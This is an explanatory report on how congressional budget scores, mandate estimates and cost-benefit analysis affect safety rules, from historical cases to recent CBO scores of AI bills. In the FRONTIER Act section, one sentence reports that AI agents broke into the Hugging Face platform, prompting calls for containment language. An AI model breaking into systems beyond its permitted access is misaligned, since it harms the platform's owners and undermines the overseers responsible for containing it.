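# How cost estimates shape which AI safety rules are passed

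## What kinds of cost estimate does a safety rule have to pass?

Before a government adopts a safety rule, its analysts usually estimate what the rule will cost. They do this for rules on car brakes and food inspection, and also for artificial intelligence (AI) safety rules, which require the companies that train the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans or report serious incidents. Legislators, White House officials and judges see the estimates at different stages, and a high estimate can lead them to delay, narrow or end a rule.

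Public debate often confuses three meanings of "cost": what the government will spend, what companies and other outside parties will spend, and what society as a whole will lose and gain. Different officials estimate each one, at different stages, and the estimates differ in legal force.

### Budget score, mandate estimate and cost-benefit analysis

A budget score is an official estimate of how a bill would change government spending and revenue. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of Congress, writes the scores for federal bills. The law requires CBO to score nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, and committees or the leadership can ask for an estimate at other stages. The score compares ten years of spending and revenue under the bill with what CBO expects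 under current law. State legislatures have an equivalent, the fiscal note.

A mandate is a requirement or prohibition that a federal bill places on companies or on state and local governments. Since the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 (UMRA), CBO has had to estimate what mandates would cost those who must comply. State and local officials had complained for years that the federal government imposed duties on them without funding, and business groups took up the same complaint, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) recounts. Opponents of the act replied that mandates may be necessary where voluntary action has failed.

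The mandate estimate covers only direct costs, so it can be smaller than a company's full compliance cost, which includes lost income as well as spending. State and local governments raised this objection in 2005 with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, arguing that lost business profits and the resulting loss of tax revenue can matter a good deal.

A cost-benefit analysis compares everything a rule costs society with everything society gains, in money where possible. Federal agencies normally write one only when they turn a statute into detailed regulations, in a formal document called a regulatory impact analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the analyses of major rules. President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011) requires regulation to take account of "benefits and costs, both quantitative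 and qualitative".

Only the cost-benefit analysis includes benefits. For example, CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the costs of a proposal to identify and sanction foreign entities that illicitly copy American AI models, but contains no figure for the thefts the bill might prevent or the value of the stolen technology. CBO put the budget cost at $35 million from 2026 to 2031, to cover the equivalent of five full-time employees and their operating expenses. It also found that the bill would impose a mandate on the private sector, because American firms would have to block some transactions that are legal today. CBO measured the cost of that mandate as the income or profit the firms would lose, which it expected to be small.

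The only savings a budget score can include are savings to the Treasury. CBO expected penalties under H.R. 8283 to reduce the deficit by less than $500,000 over the decade. If a safety law prevents a disaster that would harm private citizens, the score leaves out most of that benefit because it falls outside the federal budget.

### One law from committee to court

Suppose a member of Congress introduces an AI Testing Act that covers four companies. Before releasing a new top model, each company must test whether the model could help someone attack the power grid, and each spends $35 million a year on this testing. A Commerce Department office with a budget of $10 million a year writes the testing standards and reads the results. The act also overrides state laws on the same subject. These numbers are invented.

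CBO publishes the first estimates when a committee approves the bill. It scores the bill at $10 million a year, which Congress must still approve in a separate vote, and estimates that the mandate would cost the companies $140 million a year. The 2026 threshold for private-sector mandates is $214 million, so CBO marks the bill "under threshold". If the tests delayed sales and CBO judged that each company would also lose $20 million a year in income, the total would rise to $220 million and exceed the threshold. The override of state laws is also a mandate, but on governments. CBO's *H.R. 2571* (2026) treated a health insurance bill that way and judged that the cost would stay within the separate $107 million limit for state and local mandates.

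When a bill reaches the floor, a member may raise a point of order, an objection that the chamber's rules bar it from taking up the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023) describes two that UMRA allows. One is that the committee never published CBO's mandate estimate. The other is that a mandate on state or local governments costs more than the threshold, and the chamber can then decline to consider the bill. Members can't raise the cost objection against mandates on companies. If the Testing Act cost AI developers a billion dollars a year, CBO would report that figure and the vote could go ahead. The House passed a bill in the 2017–2018 Congress that would have extended the cost objection to private-sector mandates, and members have introduced similar bills since.

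The budget score cannot block a bill by itself either. CBO's *Cost Estimates* describes the estimates as "advisory only" and explains that the Budget Committees enforce budget rules. The score matters more in a reconciliation bill, the fast-track budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, because the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have no effect on the budget.

Congress can pass the act and the president can sign it without anyone having to estimate what the tests are worth. That work starts when the Commerce office drafts its standards and writes an impact analysis of the draft and its alternatives. Under UMRA, if a proposed rule would require spending of $100 million or more in a year, adjusted for inflation, the agency must also publish a statement of costs and benefits, consider a reasonable number of alternatives, and choose the least costly, most cost-effective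 or least burdensome one.

The draft then goes to OIRA. The companies and the office together spend $150 million a year, which makes the rule "economically significant" because it exceeds OIRA's threshold of a $100 million annual effect on the economy. The same burden on companies was well below the threshold in Congress. OIRA can see a rule twice, since its lists of pending rules include both proposed and final versions. A typical review takes about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey of federal regulation (Crews, 2026).

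Giving the job to an independent commission would no longer avoid OIRA review. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended the review to these commissions in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), though UMRA still exempts their rules from its own requirements. In *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, names the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission among the agencies that now go through OIRA review.

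Livermore (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that OIRA may suggest changes that raise a rule's net benefits, and that its review is good at delaying or stopping imprudent rules but almost never starts a new rule. Agencies choose what to regulate for legal and political reasons, and the analysis follows that choice. If the Commerce office never drafted any standards, no analyst would have to estimate the cost of the delay.

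After an agency issues a final rule, a company can challenge it in court. The judges read the impact analysis as part of the record, and a poor analysis can lead them to strike down the rule as "arbitrary or capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Livermore points out that judges look only at the rule in front of them and do not ask whether the agency should have tackled a larger risk instead.

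### Thresholds now in force

A review threshold is the cost above which a bill or rule must go through an extra procedure. The Biden administration raised the US executive branch's threshold from $100 million to $200 million, and a 2025 order by President Trump restored the old figure, according to *The week in regulations* (2026) by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of regulation. OIRA's September list, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), uses $100 million. The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn agency rules, has kept a separate $100 million threshold for "major" rules throughout.

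California's threshold applies to a bill's cost to the state and is very low by comparison. The news site CalMatters reported in May 2026 that the Senate appropriations committee sends bills that would cost the state at least $50,000 to a "suspense file", and the Assembly committee does the same at $150,000. Committee leaders then decide the bills' fate in private. CBO expected H.R. 8283 to cost federal agencies $7 million a year, which is 140 times the Senate threshold.

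The UK government's guidance, *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*, requires an independent committee to review a measure if its average yearly direct cost to business, after direct savings, is more than £10 million, or if it produces large net savings. UK departments also have to estimate costs earlier than US federal agencies do. According to the OECD's *United Kingdom*, a department must write an "options assessment" once regulation becomes its preferred policy. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) explained in one such case that it rates the evidence and analysis, not the policy itself. A bad rating therefore embarrasses a minister but doesn't stop the measure.

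| Where | Cost that counts | Threshold in 2026 | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Direct cost to the private sector in any of the first five years | $214 million | CBO reports it; no point of order over the cost |
| Congress | Direct cost to state, local and tribal governments in any of the first five years | $107 million | Members can object, and the chamber can decline to consider the bill |
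| US executive branch | Annual effect on the economy | $100 million | OIRA reviews the rule as economically significant |
| US agencies, under the Congressional Review Act | Annual effect on the economy | $100 million | The rule counts as "major" and normally waits at least 60 days |
| California Senate | Cost to the state | $50,000 | The bill goes to the suspense file |
| California Assembly | Cost to the state | $150,000 | The bill goes to the suspense file |
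| United Kingdom | Average yearly net direct cost to business | £10 million, up or down | The Regulatory Policy Committee rates the analysis |

### The arithmetic of a cost-benefit analysis

An agency relies mainly on five concepts when it weighs the benefits of a safety rule. Numbers from the invented Testing Act can illustrate several of them.

The expected value of an outcome is its size multiplied by its probability. If an AI-assisted attack on the grid would do $500 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected damage is $500 million a year.

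A tail risk is a harm that is unlikely in any one year but extremely large if it happens. The grid attack is an example. Its expected value equals that of a nuisance that costs the country $500 million every year, but at odds of 1 in 1,000 there is about a 90 per cent chance that a century passes without an attack, so a regulator could go an entire career without seeing one. The distinction also matters for budget scores. CBO gives one figure, which generally reflects "the middle of the distribution of the most likely budgetary outcomes", and if a disaster strikes in one case out of a thousand, the middle case doesn't include it.

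The value of a statistical life is the amount analysts assign to preventing one expected death, about $10 million or more in US practice. They base it on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, an agency that expects a rule to prevent ten deaths a year would count a benefit of $100 million a year.

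The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, told agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the lower rate represents society's preference for having things sooner, and the higher rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital. A billion dollars of damage fifty years from now counts as about $228 million today at 3 per cent and about $34 million at 7 per cent. Livermore notes that discounting can make even a catastrophe count for little today if it is far enough in the future.

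When nobody can estimate a rule's benefit with confidence, analysts can use break-even analysis to work out how much the rule must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs. The Testing Act costs $150 million a year and the expected damage from a grid attack is $500 million a year, so the act breaks even if testing cuts the risk by 30 per cent, from a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000. Officials must still judge whether testing could achieve that, and whether 1 in 1,000 was a sensible starting estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected damage would be only $50 million a year, and the act would cost more than it saved even if it removed the risk entirely.

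## What happened when earlier safety rules were put through cost tests?

US officials have put safety rules through cost tests since the early 1980s, but the estimates have not always decided the outcome. A favourable analysis helped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) remove most of the lead from petrol. Congress required a train-safety system that the railroad regulator expected to cost about twenty times what it would save. Nuclear regulators rejected a safety device that failed the test, and a judge cancelled a financial safeguard because officials had refused to consider its cost.

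### Lead in petrol

Oil refiners added lead to petrol from the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane. Lead from exhaust got into people's blood and harmed young children in particular. In March 1985 the EPA issued a rule lowering the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.50 that July and 0.10 in January 1986.

For the final impact analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) ran a computer model of the US refining industry under the old lead limit and a tighter one, and took the difference as the cost of the rule. They estimated that cost at $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million by 1992 because they expected demand for leaded petrol to shrink anyway.

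The economists expected drivers to save $914 million on maintenance in 1986, since lead corrodes engines and exhaust systems, and another $187 million on fuel. These savings alone exceeded the refining cost. The economists also estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the blood-lead level at which doctors recommended follow-up. They valued each case at $3,500 ($900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra schooling), or about $600 million in total. Cuts in other pollutants added $222 million in benefits.

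The children's figure was deliberately low because it left out lasting damage that treatment and schooling could not repair, and any benefit to children already below the threshold.

Two new studies had linked lead to high blood pressure, and EPA's economists calculated that the rule would prevent 5,160 deaths among middle-aged men in 1986. At $1 million per death, plus savings on illness, the blood-pressure benefits came to $5.9 billion. EPA published this figure but did not rely on it, because other scientists had not had time to check the studies. Including it raised the rule's estimated net benefit for 1986 from $1.3 billion to $7.2 billion.

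The tightest limit on lead in petrol that EPA's economists considered had the highest net benefit, whether or not they counted effects on blood pressure and whatever they assumed about drivers who put leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded. EPA later reviewed 15 of its own impact analyses and found that the lead analysis had produced the largest gain in net benefits, $6.7 billion, by supporting a much stricter standard. It also concluded that cost-benefit analysis leads to stricter environmental rules as often as to weaker ones.

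EPA still did not ban lead altogether, because some older engines might have needed it to protect their valves. It asked the public for evidence on how much lead they needed. A congressman asked GAO, Congress's auditor, how far EPA had considered farm machinery, and GAO (1986) reported to him.

The economists could measure the harm from lead directly. In blood samples from a national health survey in the late 1970s, average lead levels rose and fell with the amount of lead used in petrol, even from season to season. The harm was happening to many people every day, so nobody had to estimate the probability of a disaster.

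### Positive train control

Fatal train collisions are rare, and the same method gave the opposite answer for equipment meant to prevent them. Positive train control (PTC) automatically stops or slows a train when the crew misses a signal or goes too fast. Federal accident investigators first asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to study automatic controls after a collision in Connecticut killed four people in 1969. FRA reported to Congress in 1994 and again in 2004 that the safety benefits were too small to justify requiring such controls.

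Both chambers of Congress had already passed versions of a House bill to require positive train control (PTC) when a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on at Chatsworth in Los Angeles on 12 September 2008, killing 25 people. Senators cited the crash when they gave final approval on 1 October, and the bill became law two weeks later. It required PTC by the end of 2015 on most passenger lines and on busy freight lines that carry gases poisonous to inhale. According to Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, the hearings and committee reports contained no analysis of the benefits and costs of alternatives.

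FRA's estimates came a year later, when the agency wrote the detailed rule. Roskind (2009), in *Positive Train Control Systems*, put the 20-year cost at $9.55 billion with a 7 per cent discount rate and $13.21 billion at 3 per cent. The estimated safety benefits were $440 million and $674 million, respectively. Once the system was running, railroads would spend about $816 million a year on maintenance to prevent about $65 million a year in accident losses. Roskind wrote that the costs would far exceed the benefits, but that the law required FRA to issue the rule.

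The analysis did count rare, deadly crashes, though Roskind had to add them by hand. FRA's database of accidents that PTC could have prevented left out most of them, partly because investigators had not yet recorded a cause and partly because few happened in the years it covered. Roskind took five major crashes from the previous forty years, which had killed 106 people, and estimated their cost in four steps:

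1. FRA had cost estimates for two of the five. Chatsworth cost $383 million, and a 2005 chlorine leak at Graniteville, South Carolina, cost $189 million.
2. Those two crashes killed 34 people, so the average cost was $16.8 million per death, including injuries and damage.
3. Applying that average to all 106 deaths gave $1.78 billion over forty years, or $44.6 million a year.
4. Smaller accidents added $63.9 million a year. Roskind then assumed that PTC would prevent 60 per cent of the total, because other safety measures had already dealt with a quarter of it and PTC would stop 80 per cent of the rest.

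Most changes in these assumptions would not close the gap. The analysis valued a statistical life at $6 million. Doubling that value, and the value of injuries with it, would add about $46 million a year to the benefits. PTC would have to prevent more than two crashes the size of Chatsworth every year to pay for itself on safety alone. However, Roskind based the cost of the worst accidents on those that had already happened, so the estimate left out events such as a chlorine leak in a large city, which could kill far more people than Graniteville did.

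Roskind also kept possible commercial gains out of the main comparison. PTC data could help railroads save fuel, run trains closer to schedule and win freight from trucks. Railroads had told FRA that they expected no such gains, but several were already installing the systems voluntarily, which Roskind thought contradicted their statements. With these gains included, total benefits would match the costs within about 20 years at a 3 per cent discount rate and 25 years at 7 per cent. But these gains depended on extra software that did not yet work. GAO also reported FRA's finding that costs outweighed the safety benefits, and described business benefits only as a future possibility.

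The cost estimate influenced the details of the rule. The Federal Railroad Administration exempted some passenger routes with little freight traffic, which lowered the cost of trackside equipment, and dropped some monitoring requirements. But its 2010 rule, *Positive Train Control Systems*, still required railroads to install these systems because Congress had already mandated them.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

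In March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments, the sealed structures around a reactor that keep radioactive material in. If the pressure inside rises too far during an accident, operators open a vent to keep the containment from bursting. The vent also releases radioactive material, and a filter would catch much of it.

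The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered more reliable vents in March 2012 without a cost-benefit test. NRC (2012) justified the order by finding that the vents were needed for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. To require changes at an existing plant, the NRC must normally show that they would substantially increase safety and that the benefits justify the cost. If the commissioners find that a change is necessary for adequate protection, the cost test does not apply, and the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* says that the agency may not consider cost at all. Its staff added that officials should not use the exception to justify a measure that has failed the cost test.

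The NRC staff did not apply the exception to filters. They judged that delaying the release and evacuating nearby residents would keep the risk to public health low. A filter would mainly reduce land contamination, and the NRC did not count economic losses when deciding what adequate protection required.

Filters therefore had to pass the cost test. The staff's best estimate was that each reactor had a 2 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident in which a vent or filter would help. Across 31 reactors, that is about one accident every 1,600 years. The staff multiplied the harm a filter would prevent by that probability. They estimated that a filter would reduce the expected radiation dose to people within 50 miles by 8.2 rem per reactor per year. The NRC valued each rem at $2,000, which gives $16,400 a year, or about $290,000 over a reactor's remaining 25 years at a 3 per cent discount rate.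 The staff made similar calculations for workers' health and for property on and off the site.

The analysts applied the cost test to filters and to a cheaper option, a stronger vent that would keep working after the reactor core had melted. They then repeated both calculations assuming accidents were ten times as likely.

| Per reactor, millions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
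| Stronger vent, best estimate | 0.78 | 2.03 | −1.25 |
| Stronger vent, accidents ten times as likely | 7.77 | 2.03 | +5.74 |
| Filter, best estimate | 1.34 | 16.13 | −14.8 |
| Filter, accidents ten times as likely | 13.39 | 16.13 | −2.74 |

On these figures, a filter's benefits would match its cost only if each reactor had roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of an accident per year, about twelve times the staff's estimate.

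The severity of the accident mattered as much as its probability. One modelled accident caused $850 million of damage to property outside the plant. A more pessimistic simulation, which assumed that the plant's own water pools and sprays would trap less radioactive material, gave a total economic cost of $33 billion. Avoiding a loss of that size would be worth $11.6 million per reactor even at the original probability. Similar assumptions raised the health benefit to $5.6 million, if the NRC also doubled the value it placed on avoiding each rem of radiation exposure, as the staff were considering. The two benefits total $17.2 million, slightly more than the filter's cost. However, some outside parties told the NRC that a filter might cost two or three times the $15 million the staff had assumed for installing it.

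The staff recommended filters even though the best estimate was so unfavourable. They argued that the risk estimates were too uncertain to rely on, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*. The nuclear industry replied that plants had more effective ways to avoid a release. In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents. They also gave the staff a year to prepare a technical case for a possible rule on filters, according to ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation*. The stronger vents had also failed the cost test at the best estimate, so the commissioners did not base their decision on that test alone.

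Two years later the staff changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a more detailed study had lowered the estimated chance of core damage. Plants were also preparing to pump in water from outside during an accident, which would cool the molten core and protect the containment without a filter. The staff found that even without a filter, an individual's risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal, so adding one could not count as a substantial improvement on that measure, whatever it cost.

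The safety goal measures the risk of death to individuals, so it does not count land that people cannot return to. Filters did better when the staff considered the area of contaminated land and the number of people who would need long-term protection. The study also left out sabotage and terrorism. Most other countries with nuclear plants were requiring filters at most of their plants, and regulators there seemed to consider a smaller release reason enough. In the US analysis, the low probability of an accident outweighed that advantage.

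In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against asking for public comment on filters, according to a statement by Senator Edward Markey in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015).

### Body scanners and break-even analysis

The NRC could at least estimate how often a reactor might fail, but the Department of Homeland Security has rarely been able to say how likely a terrorist attack is or how much a rule would reduce the chance. Its agencies have therefore often used break-even analysis.

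The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing airport body scanners before it had written a rule for them, and sped up after a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit in December 2009. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that TSA should have asked for public comment first, but let the agency keep using them. TSA issued the final rule in 2016, with an analysis of how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack for the benefits to equal the costs.

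If scanners cost $300 million a year and a bombed airliner would cost the country $6 billion (both invented numbers), the scanners break even by preventing one bombing every twenty years. Officials must still guess whether they would prevent that many, and the figure doesn't account for attackers who choose a different target. An official who believes that attacks are common will find the figure reassuring, while a sceptic can use it to reject the rule. The scanners were already in airports when TSA published its break-even analysis.

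### *MetLife v. FSOC*

Officials who leave cost out altogether risk having a court overturn their decision. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators. It can place a company under stricter Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the whole economy. In December 2014, FSOC designated MetLife, the largest US life insurer, for this supervision, and MetLife sued.

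The dispute was about a tail risk. FSOC assumed that MetLife was in severe distress and examined how the damage might spread, but did not estimate how likely that distress was. It also declined to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, arguing that the law did not require it to. The Federal Reserve had not yet written its capital rules for insurers, so nobody could give a firm figure for the cost.

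Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation in March 2016. She found that FSOC had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress, although it had promised in its own guidance to make such assessments, and that it had not properly supported its claims about the losses MetLife's trading partners would suffer. She also ruled that FSOC should have considered cost, relying on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate mercury from power plants. She reasoned that heavy new costs could weaken MetLife and make distress more likely, so cost was relevant to the risk FSOC was supposed to assess.

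FSOC appealed, but the government dropped the case in 2018 under the Trump administration. The court never ruled on whether the benefits of supervising MetLife exceeded the costs, because FSOC had given it no estimate of either. FSOC's failure to consider costs was only one of the grounds for the decision against it, and its failure to keep a promise in its guidance might have been enough by itself.

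The wording of the law makes a large difference to whether regulators consider cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost once it finds that a measure is needed for adequate protection. The Dodd-Frank Act did not mention cost, but it required the Financial Stability Oversight Council to weigh other "risk-related factors" as it saw fit, and a judge interpreted that phrase to include cost.

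### How CBO prices terrorism insurance

CBO's usual mid-range estimate leaves out most disasters, but the agency makes an exception for terrorism insurance, where the government has promised to pay if there is an attack.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after insurers had stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Under the 2019 extension, the government shares insurers' losses once an attack costs the industry more than $200 million. It pays 80 per cent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to an industry total of $100 billion a year, and can recover some of this later through a surcharge on commercial policies.

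CBO calculates an expected value from the insurance industry's views on the probability of different losses, from none to very large ones. A middle estimate would be zero, because in most years there is no large attack and the government pays nothing. CBO also counts the expected surcharges and warns that actual spending could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

A budget score can therefore include a rare event, even one that is very hard to predict. CBO could estimate the program's cost because insurers had already built models of terrorist attacks and the law fixed the government's share of the losses. Like any budget score, this one leaves out deaths and the losses that people and companies bear themselves. Congress has extended the program several times despite the score, with strong support from insurers and property developers.

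### What the cases have in common

Cost tests strongly supported safety rules when the harm was common and easy to measure, as with lead. When the harm was rare, its low probability made the estimated benefit small. Rules against rare disasters went ahead mainly when Congress ordered them, as with train control, or when the law let an agency set the cost test aside, as with the first order for nuclear vents. Neither condition applied to the proposal to require filters on those vents, which failed. TSA used break-even analysis to present a rule without estimating its benefits, but the analysis could not show that the rule was worth having.

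The tests may still have been right about rare disasters. Train control would have needed to prevent an implausible number of crashes to justify its cost on safety grounds, and the NRC's staff had good reasons to think that water would remove much of the radioactive material a filter would catch. The decision on filters was closer, because it depended on how severe an accident the staff chose to model.

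These cases are well known because something surprising happened in them, so they are not a random sample and cannot show how often cost estimates block good safety rules or let bad ones through. They are also all American, and in each of them the risk was already on the government's agenda. Livermore notes that catastrophic risks have largely stayed outside cost-benefit analysis. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public cost-benefit assessment that tried to value preventing pandemics, regulating hostile AI or preventing bioterrorism.

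## How does a congressional cost estimate affect an AI bill?

The AI bills that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has scored since 2023 would cost the Treasury very little. Four of the estimates range from about $1 million to $35 million over roughly five years, and costs of that size are unlikely to stop a bill from passing. An AI bill is more vulnerable to CBO's estimate of what it would cost companies, and to the Byrd rule, which the Senate uses to decide whether a provision belongs in a budget reconciliation bill.

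### An estimate, line by line

CBO filled in every line of its standard form for H.R. 8283, the bill against foreign copying of American AI models. The heading identifies the version CBO scored, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April 2026. CBO published its estimate five weeks later. If the House amends a bill on the floor, the committee-stage estimate may no longer match it.

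The table in CBO's estimate for H.R. 8283 has a row for direct spending, which is money that agencies can spend without a new vote each year, and a row for revenues, which covers taxes and fines. The penalties that firms would pay under the bill affect both rows, because agencies could spend part of that money without further approval from Congress. CBO put an asterisk in each row, meaning an increase or decrease of less than $500,000. The deficit row combines the two.

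The $35 million appears lower in CBO's table, as spending subject to appropriation. CBO leaves it out of the deficit row because it depends on Congress's yearly funding bills, so a bill can need $35 million and still show almost no effect on the deficit. CBO estimated direct spending and revenue for ten years, through 2036, but appropriations only through 2031. The table therefore includes only five years of spending on a programme that costs $7 million a year for as long as it exists.

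CBO bases most of these estimates on the number of staff a bill would require. H.R. 9466 would have told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI systems. CBO's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) estimates that this would take one employee at $270,000 a year. S. 2293 would have set up a council of chief AI officers from 24 federal agencies, and CBO's *S. 2293, AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023) puts the cost of five staff, travel and computer systems at about $2 million a year. H.R. 3447 would make exporters of advanced AI chips adopt safeguards, which might include location trackers or on-site audits. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that ten employees, at an average of $240,000 each, would write the rules, process licence applications and look for unlicensed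 exporters.

H.R. 8283 fits this pattern less well. CBO expected the bill to cost $7 million a year, but five employees at $240,000 each would cost only $1.2 million. Most of the rest would presumably pay for the online platforms where agencies would collect and share information about threats.

| Bill | Staff CBO expected | Cost to agencies | Mandate on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9466 (2024), voluntary AI guidelines | 1 | $1 million, 2025–2029 | None |
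| S. 2293 (2023), council of chief AI officers | 5 | $11 million, 2023–2028 | None |
| H.R. 3447 (2026), chip security | 10 | $12 million, 2026–2031 | Yes, under threshold |
| H.R. 8283 (2026), AI model theft | 5 | $35 million, 2026–2031 | Yes, under threshold |

When a bill permits spending without requiring it, CBO has to guess how much the agency will spend. H.R. 7003 would let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau hire up to 25 experts. CBO assumed the bureau would use the authority as fully as it could and estimated the cost at $45 million through 2031.

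A low score does not carry a bill through Congress. H.R. 9466 and S. 2293 both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

CBO must also state whether a bill would raise direct spending or deficits in any of the four decades after its ten-year window. For H.R. 8283, it answered "< $2.5 billion" for spending, which is a ceiling rather than a forecast, and "No" for deficits. Because both questions cover only increases, the answers would not show the savings if a safety law spared the Treasury huge disaster costs in 2045. Reformers have proposed ways to count such savings.

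The form also shows whether pay-as-you-go rules apply. Under a 2010 law, the White House budget office keeps a running total of how new laws change direct spending and revenue, and if the total would add to the deficit, the president must order automatic cuts in some programmes. The rules apply to H.R. 8283 because it would bring in a small amount of money from penalties. They did not apply to H.R. 9466 or S. 2293, which relied entirely on yearly appropriations, and they would not apply to a safety bill that only pays for staff.

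CBO counts the fines it expects from a bill as a cut in the deficit, so a law that companies often broke would score better than one they obeyed. S. 836, for example, would extend an existing children's privacy law to teenagers under 17. According to CBO's *S. 836, Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act* (2026), fines under the existing law averaged $50 million a year over the past decade, and the bill would nearly double the number of young people it covers. CBO therefore expected another $164 million in fines by 2035 and recorded the whole sum as a cut in the deficit. It did not subtract the $16 million that agencies would need for enforcement and studies, because Congress would have to appropriate that money.

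### What counts as a cost to companies

The estimate ends with a statement on mandates. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 covers only enforceable duties, so it doesn't apply to voluntary guidelines like those in H.R. 9466.

CBO counts what companies would have to spend to comply and any income they would lose if the bill restricts what they may sell. UMRA does not mention lost income, but CBO includes it because it reasons that a mandate can prohibit an activity as well as require one. In 2011 it counted the income that makers of certain synthetic chemicals would lose if Congress banned the chemicals, and in 2026 it applied the same reasoning to the transactions that H.R. 8283 would block.

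Other parts of CBO's method lower the estimate. CBO assumes that companies comply as efficiently as possible, and it subtracts any direct savings from compliance. It leaves out wider effects on jobs, prices and economic output, as well as anything companies must already spend under existing laws or professional standards. S. 278, a children's social media bill, would have required platforms to delete young children's accounts. CBO expected the extra cost to be small because the platforms already complied voluntarily or could easily do so. An AI law that required what companies already do would get a low cost estimate for the same reason.

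The Chip Security Act shows how a bill's legal form can affect which costs are counted. Exporters already need a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, and the government does not promise to grant one. CBO concluded that new conditions on the licence are not mandates, so if the Commerce Department made chip companies add location trackers, the estimate would not include the cost of designing and fitting them. The only mandate CBO found was a duty on firms without licences to supply information on request, and it expected them to have that information already.

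CBO could not tell whether S. 836 would cost companies more than the threshold. The bill would require websites and apps to notify parents before sending children's data abroad, but there are more than 200 million sites and apps, and the companies do not disclose where they store data or how old their users are. CBO also did not count the advertising income that companies would lose when they could no longer collect young people's data for direct advertising, because it did not regard that loss as a direct cost. This seems inconsistent with its treatment of H.R. 8283, where lost income was the whole cost of the mandate. CBO probably treated the bills differently because H.R. 8283 bans the profitable transaction itself, while S. 836 bans collecting data that makes a later sale more profitable.

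Both problems could arise with the FRONTIER Act, a broad federal bill on frontier AI from July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and oversee the organisations that check developers' compliance. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what a framework must contain. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At that point, the bill had not reached the stage at which CBO must score it.

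California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. Based on its past practice, CBO could therefore treat most of the work under a similar federal bill as already required and estimate a low added cost. But a future official would write the bill's detailed requirements, and CBO often cannot estimate the cost of a mandate when Congress leaves its scope to an agency. If CBO reported that it "cannot determine" the cost, neither supporters nor opponents would have a number to cite.

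### When a mandate exceeds the threshold

Few bills reach the $214 million threshold for mandates on companies. CBO reviewed 539 bills in 2014 and found private-sector mandates in 75. Twelve of the 75 exceeded the threshold, and CBO could not determine the cost for nine others. Congress passed 224 laws that year, and five contained private-sector mandates above the threshold. Three of the five extended government fees, and one extended a duty on health insurers. Only the fifth, which regulated a group of compounds as anabolic steroids, resembled a safety rule.

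In UMRA's first 19 years, CBO counted 97 laws with private-sector mandates above the threshold, about five a year, and 13 laws with mandates on governments above the threshold for those. Members can raise the cost objection only against mandates on governments, which may explain part of the gap. Congress may also have had fewer reasons to impose expensive duties on states.

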